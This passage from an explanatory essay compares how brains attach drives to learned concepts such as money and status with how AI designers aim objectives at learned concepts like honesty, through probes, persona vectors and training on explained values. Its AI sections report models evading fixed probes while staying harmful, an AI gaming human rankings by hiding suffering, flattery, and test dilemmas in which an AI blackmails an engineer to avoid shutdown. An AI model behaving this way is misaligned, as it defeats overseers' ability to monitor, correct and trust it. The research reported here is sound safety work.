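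Yet people seem to treat money as more than a tool. They often keep a few coins or notes that no longer buy anything. They respond to the number printed on money as well as to what it will buy, so a 3% pay rise may feel like good news even when prices have risen by 5%. In Britain, young adults thought it inappropriate to give their mother money as a present. They found a token that she could spend only on books more acceptable, even though money is more flexible.

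Lea and Webley suggest that money acts like a drug on two evolved motives. One is enjoyment of trade, which may have grown out of exchanging favours. The other is pleasure in playing with small objects, which makes coins attractive to children. Both proposals are speculative. Chimpanzees can learn to barter in a laboratory, but there is no evidence that they trade in the wild.

In a commentary on Lea and Webley's article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie objected that neither motive explains the oddities they list. A love of trading, for example, does not explain why people ignore inflation. He proposed that money excites people because it is a prize that is hard to win. Several of his acquaintances admitted being tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, just to feel that they had won. But a predictable salary can lose its thrill even when it buys as much as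 ever. Temporal-difference learning also predicts this, because a fully expected payment produces no prediction error.

Another commentary, *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), argued that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to reveal much about money. In *Money* (2006), their reply to the critics, Lea and Webley maintained that money is both. They had already admitted that someone ingenious enough could stretch either metaphor to cover all the evidence. The distinction still helps separate the question of what money can buy from the question of what receiving it does to the brain, which are easy to confuse.

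### Chimpanzees with tokens and people in scanners

Experiments with chimpanzees show that an animal needs little innate preparation to learn to work for tokens. In the 1930s John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that dispensed grapes. They then learned to lift a weighted lever to earn chips, and preferred chips that bought grapes to brass ones that bought nothing. No ancestor of these animals had used money, so an ordinary ability to learn must have been enough to make them work for the chips. The experiment does not show whether they valued the chips for their own sake or only as a means to get grapes.

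Brain imaging suggests that people can respond to money before they spend it. Lea and Webley cite an experiment that paid participants in vouchers for an online bookshop. The prospect of an immediate voucher activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though any books would take days to arrive.

Money and praise activate some of the same brain areas. In 2008 Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned 19 people while they gambled for money and while they read descriptions of themselves that they believed strangers had chosen. Winning money and reading flattering descriptions increased activity in overlapping parts of the striatum.

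The overlap in the striatum's responses to money and praise doesn't show that the desires for them have a common innate origin. The striatum responds to learned rewards as well as innate ones, and money activates it even though money is too recent an invention to have its own innate circuit. If learning can produce this response to money, it could also have produced the response to praise. The participants were adults who had probably received praise together with hugs, sweets and good marks throughout childhood.

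The scans are also coarse, typically measuring activity in cubes about 3 millimetres wide. At the density of the human cortex, each cube would contain roughly half a million neurons, so money and praise could activate the same cube through different cells. Evidence for an innate response to praise would have to come from the steering regions, or from infants too young to have learned what praise leads to.

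### What each explanation predicts

The four candidate explanations differ most clearly in unusual cases:

| Explanation | Secret admiration | Money that can no longer be spent | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate concept of rank | Pleasant if it counts as rank | Attractive only if it still marks rank | Depend little on upbringing |
| Innate proxies linked to a learned concept | Pleasant, because the thought of the admirer triggers the drive | Attractive if other people would admire its owner | Depend on sensitivity to faces, voices and gaze, and on early social experience |
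| Conditioned reinforcer | Pleasant if admiration has led to good things before | Attractive at first, then less so | Depend on what rank or money has brought in the past |
| Mere means | Of no interest unless it might become useful | Worthless as soon as the owner knows | Depend on a person's other goals and on what rank or money can achieve locally |

The evidence on secret admiration is thin but fairly consistent. Byrnes's example of Tom Hanks comes from introspection. The Hanoi students worked harder for a rank that they could not prove, and the participants in Izuma's scanning study responded to praise from strangers who could probably do little for them. Researchers could test this better by telling each volunteer that a particular stranger admired them, guaranteeing that the two would never meet and that nobody else would find out, and then measuring how much the volunteer would pay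 to hear more.

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether genes, testosterone or early experience explains why some people want status more than others, but they report that having status can strengthen the desire for it. In one experiment, participants whom the researchers had described as highly respected in their industry cared more about whether a negotiating partner showed them respect. Eating, by contrast, reduces hunger. A drive for rank, if there is one, may therefore lack a fullness signal like the one Liu and colleagues found in mice for company. But people with high status also have more to lose, which could produce the same result without an innate drive.

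The evidence favours the view that people want rank partly for its own sake, and that this desire attaches to a learned concept of how others regard them. The desire is plausibly partly innate, because it is so widespread and because several crude cues could train it. But no human study has separated the effects of innate proxies from those of a lifetime of conditioning, and no study's results require an innate concept of rank to explain them.

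An innate drive aimed at money itself is very unlikely. Money appeals to people mostly because it is useful, and conditioning can explain some of the attachment that remains when it no longer is. Much of the rest may be a desire for rank. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which people often preferred to earn more than others, even if everyone, including themselves, would then have less. People cared more about their relative position in income and house size than in health and safety, which are harder for others to see. Relative income also has practical value, since neighbours may compete for the same houses, but this does not explain why someone with more money than she could ever spend would mind being the second-richest person she knows.

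## Aiming an AI's objective at a concept it has learned: arguments and experiments

AI designers face their own grounding problem when they want a system to be honest or to care about human welfare. A program can detect checkmate, but nobody has written a rule it could use to detect whether a sentence is honest. A language model does learn a concept of honesty, but the concept is a pattern of activity spread over many units, and no designer chose where it would form.

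### The pointers problem

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described the designers' difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In his opening example, an AI tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures, so they rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide, which they would much prefer.

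The person cares about a latent variable, something in their model of the world that they can infer but not observe directly. If z is what is really happening and x is the set of pictures, the person's values are a function U(z). Their rankings reveal only the value they expect after seeing the pictures:

score = E[U(z) | x]

Suppose a peaceful world is worth 100 and a world with a genocide is worth 0. If the pictures leave the viewer 95% sure that a world is peaceful, it scores 95 whether or not it contains a genocide. If more cheerful pictures of the world with the genocide make the viewer 99% sure, that world scores 99, higher than the peaceful one. An AI trained to maximise the score could therefore do well by improving the pictures. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, describes the result as an AI that treats suffering as acceptable if no human can see it.

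Rewarding the AI for z itself would avoid this, but only if something in the AI's world model corresponds to z. Someone who wants their ancestors' spirits to rest in peace cares about something that an accurate model of physics would probably leave out. The AI may also use different concepts from ours. For example, it might predict crops very well from forty chemical and biological measurements of the soil, none of which matches a gardener's idea of healthy soil. Even if the AI has a matching concept, designers still have to find it and make the objective depend on it. A follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates several related problems that people had discussed under this name.

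The genome's task was easier than an AI designer's in one way, because DNA contains no concept of respect that the brain's concept has to match. Natural selection kept whatever circuits led to more offspring. A designer has a particular concept in mind and can fail by aiming the AI at a slightly different one.

### What designers can do that a genome cannot

Designers have fewer attempts than evolution had, but they have much better access to the learner:

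| | Genome | AI designers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | A huge number of genomes over many generations | Far fewer training runs |
| Foresight | None | Can plan for a particular concept |
| Access to the learner | Ends at conception, before any concepts exist | Can inspect and change the network during and after training |
| Examples of the concept | Only those that innate detectors can pick out | Thousands, with labels from people or other AIs |
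| Starting point | A newborn brain | A language model that has already learned human concepts from text |
| Test of success | Survival and reproduction in real environments | Whatever the designers think of measuring |

The most important difference between a genome and an AI's designers is timing. Turner argues that a genome cannot specify a connection to a concept whose location in the brain depends on later learning. Designers can wait until a network has learned the concept, then run labelled examples through it and see which activity distinguishes examples of the concept from the others.

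Evolution's main advantage over AI designers was repeated testing in the situations that mattered. An animal whose drive attached to the wrong object in ordinary life tended to leave fewer offspring. Designers mostly test an AI in situations they have thought of, and it may behave differently in others.

Turner concluded that the genome either solved the problem in a way designers can copy, solved it in a way they cannot copy, or did not solve it. If designers succeed by inspecting a trained network and labelling thousands of examples, they will have used tools that no genome had, so Turner could still be right that the genome never solved the problem. The question would also be less urgent for designers, since they would not need the genome's solution. Gradient routing is more relevant to the genome because it acts before the network has learned the concept.

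### Rewarding a network according to its internal activity

One way to aim an objective at a learned concept is to train a small classifier, called a probe, that estimates from the network's activity whether the concept is present. The simplest kind of probe calculates:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the activity of the units in one layer, the w values are weights and b is a constant. Researchers run honest and dishonest answers through the network and adjust the w values until z is positive for the dishonest answers and negative for the honest ones. They can then train the network to keep z low.

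A probe of a model's internal activity can reveal information about the quality of its answers that the model's own grades leave out. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemma-3-12B make 256 attempts to correct each of its false claims. They chose the best attempt either with probes or by asking the model to grade its attempts from 1 to 10. The probes did nearly 15 percentage points better.

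But training against a probe can make it useless. Suppose activity in two units represents dishonesty, and the probe reads only one of them. The penalty falls if the network stops giving dishonest answers, but also if it keeps giving them and represents dishonesty only in the other unit. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these changes, so training favours whichever lowers it most easily. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A gull chick pecks at a striped rod only if someone brings one, whereas training keeps changing the network in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

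*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both failure and success. The researchers started with two language models that complied with harmful requests and trained them against a probe for harmfulness. For each word or part of a word in an answer, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) was:

loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A word with z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and a word with z = −1 or lower adds nothing. A second term discouraged changes to the models' answers to ordinary requests.

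When the probe stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then updated the probe after each change to the model. They ran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers through the current model and adjusted the probe to separate them again. Training with the updated probe made the models much less harmful.

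The same method made the language model Qwen3-14B more honest without harming its general abilities. The test checked whether the model, when put under pressure, contradicted a belief it had already stated. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, any one of which could flag an answer. Before training, the model wrote an article on request proving that *T. rex* never existed. After training, it answered the request with an objection that the animal was real.

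A linear probe could still detect dishonesty after training with the updated probes. When the researchers fitted a new one from scratch, it scored a dishonest answer higher than an honest one 98–99% of the time, compared with 99% before training.

The harmfulness results were messier. When a user asked how to make a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their other answers were garbled. The probe penalised activity associated with harm but did not specify what a good answer would be.

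### When probes kept working

How researchers use the probe also matters. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had the small language model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies in a test fell from 23% to 14%. Using a classifier based only on the text instead of the probe lowered it to 11%.

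After this training, the probe still gave a toxic reply a higher score than a harmless one 98% of the time. A new probe did so 93% of the time, compared with 77% when the model had trained on the text classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer one reply over another may lead the network to keep representing the difference.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe's score directly as a penalty while the model learned from toxic comments. This reduced the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and the probe became slightly less accurate. With a direct penalty, the training process can calculate exactly which changes in activity would lower the score, which may make the probe easier to evade. They ran each experiment only once and tested 100 replies, so a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence that the penalty had any effect.

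Prasad and colleagues kept the activity that the probes scored out of the trained model's reach. Their system worked as follows:

1. One probe found the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false.
2. When a claim seemed false, the model received a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processed the response, and further probes scored the retraction or correction from the copy's activity.
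4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The probes had been trained on judgements from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. It cost about $3,800 to use the probes for most of the training, compared with an estimated $344,000 to use Gemini directly.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The other 13 came from the corrections themselves.

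Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had evaded the probes. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not improved simply by claiming less. The probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. This is good evidence that the model did not evade the probes during 360 steps of training, though they accept that longer training might lead to evasion. Gemini labelled the training examples and graded the results, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

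Wehner and Fritz note that some people call training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", because it could ruin the tools people need to catch misbehaviour. That need is growing as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Probes survived training in a few experiments, which is a reason to study the method further, but a company that relied on it would also want probes that it never used for training.

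### Drift in a network's concepts

A fixed connection can fail if the network changes how it represents the concept, an objection one reader raised to Byrnes's sketch of imprinting. The experiments with fixed probes show a similar problem in artificial networks, but there the training pushed directly against the probe, whereas a brain's concepts would drift for other reasons.

Some evidence suggests that a probe can also lose accuracy when the model isn't trained against it. After Wehner and Fritz trained their model with the text classifier, probes that had played no part in the training correctly ordered toxic and harmless replies only 87% of the time. But a new probe did even worse, so the model may now represent toxicity less clearly, not just in a different place.

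An updated probe keeps working despite drift because its weights are refitted to the same examples. This resembles the proposal that a genome could find a concept from stored examples. However, designers have 1,500 labelled answers and can repeat the search after every change to the network. No known process in the brain does this, although innate cues that kept working throughout childhood could have a similar effect by supplying new examples.

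Reading from a frozen copy avoids drift altogether. The copy is a fixed standard for the trained model, somewhat as a memorised song is for a young zebra finch. But the copy learns nothing new, so if the trained model became much more capable, the copy might no longer represent its answers well enough to evaluate them.

Neither method determines what the concept should cover in new cases. Suppose a model starts to mislead people with true but carefully selected statements, and no labelled example shows this. An updated probe would still track the old concept of dishonesty and might miss the new kind completely. Someone would have to notice the problem and label new examples.

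### Adding a trait's direction during training

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can produce one from nothing more than a description of the trait. They have a model write answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, and subtract the average activity for one set from the average for the other:

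v = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Subtracting the vector from a trained model's activity suppresses the trait. Researchers can also add the vector during training so that the model learns less of the trait from the data. If the data contains some cruel answers, for example, they can add the vector for cruelty to the model's activity throughout training and remove it afterwards.

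As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose activity along the cruelty direction starts at 1, and the model would predict the training data best at 5. Ordinary training pushes the activity up towards 5. If the researchers add 6 with the vector, the total is 7, so training pushes it down instead. When they remove the vector, the model is no crueller than before training, and may be less cruel.

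Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of manipulation and malice, then had another AI rate the trained model's answers to new questions from 0 to 100 for "evil". The average was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the vector for evil added. With milder training data, adding the vector reduced the average from 34.3 to 1.3.

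The direction of the vector mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil in place and a vector for flattery left 95%. Grant and colleagues also measured the direction in which training pushed the model's activity. Adding the right vector reversed the push in every case they tested, covering six traits in Qwen and evil in three other models. When they forced the push in one direction or the other, the model became more or less evil as predicted. But when they removed this part of the push altogether, adding the vector still gave some protection, so the reversal is only part of the explanation.

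The vector also blocked learning that had nothing to do with evil. In one experiment, all the evil answers were in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% when the researchers had added the vector. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. Most of the remaining evil disappeared when the model's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training.

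This method requires access to a network that already has the concept. Qwen could represent evil before the experiment, and the researchers found the direction for it by comparing Qwen's activity on two sets of answers. A genome could do nothing similar before birth. The nearest biological idea is Byrnes's proposal that the steering subsystem changes how a predictor learns at particular moments, but nobody has shown that brains offset an unwanted trait in this way.

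### Training on text that explains the intended values

Designers can also describe the target in words. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The others involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

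The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and others in which a user described their own dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens, meaning words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
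|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the explanations accounted for most of the effect. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

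Training on similar dilemmas also did not improve results on separate, broader tests of the model's behaviour, while training on the advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An example of good behaviour fits both "be honest and accept oversight" and "do not misbehave in this kind of story", and Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned something closer to the second.

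Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories were about blackmail, but the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know exactly which features of the stories matter.

The text a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different sets of values, then gave them all the same further training. The models came to hold different values, apparently because the documents influenced which of several possible lessons each model drew from the examples.

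A model can know about the intended values without acting on them. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". The models had learned the concept of Claude's values, but it was only partly connected to their own behaviour. The grounding problem can therefore remain even when a system can explain the concept fluently.

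Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already noted a similar gap. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, and it carried over badly to tasks that involved using software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The gains from explaining values are real, but they came from a limited set of tests and don't show that a model will apply those values everywhere.

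### Copying approval reward

Byrnes thinks approval reward is one reason people keep to their friends' standards when nobody is watching. Designers might therefore want to build a similar drive into an AI, but he doubts that the AI version would be safe.

His account of the human circuit suggests two problems for an AI built with a similar one. The circuit responds to how pleased someone seems, so the AI could satisfy it by flattering people or hiding bad news, much as the AI in Wentworth's example could improve the pictures. The circuit also rewards an enemy's displeasure, so an AI that mistook a friend for an enemy could want to upset them.

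The reward depends on how much seems to be at stake, so an AI that became much more powerful than people might care as little about our approval as Byrnes's son cared about a four-year-old's. Designers could keep the reward high whatever the stakes, but they would then be inventing a new drive rather than copying one that has worked in people.

Even in people, the drive has mixed results, since it can make someone honest among honest friends but cruel in a cruel gang. It also develops over a long childhood among people of roughly equal power, which an AI would not have. Nobody has found the neurons for the proposed circuit, so designers have only a rough verbal description to copy.

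### Which lessons from biology have been tested

The experiments on language models were engineering projects, not tests of theories about animals, but some bear directly on ideas that biologists and their readers had raised. The clearest case is drift, where a fixed connection to a learned concept failed under training and one that kept following the same examples did much better.

Examples of good behaviour are often not enough to pick out the intended concept. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved scores on that test but not on broader ones. Varied examples and explanations helped. Earlier work on gradient routing, and Ullman and colleagues' hand-recognition program, had shown that the examples need not all be correct or labelled.

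The analogy with imprinting suggests attaching an objective to a concept early, while few rival concepts exist, and then making the connection hard to change. None of these experiments tested that. It would be difficult in language models, because they learn thousands of concepts at once from text and have no equivalent of a nest where the right object is the only large thing that moves. The results with fixed probes also suggest that it would be a mistake to fix the connection while the network's concepts are still changing.

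The social drives are even further from being tested. Nobody in these studies gave a language model anything like the way people echo one another's feelings, or let a population of agents evolve a reward for approval. Researchers could start with small simulated agents that have to learn one another's signs of approval, then check whether the agents still pursue approval after flattery and deception become easier ways to get it.
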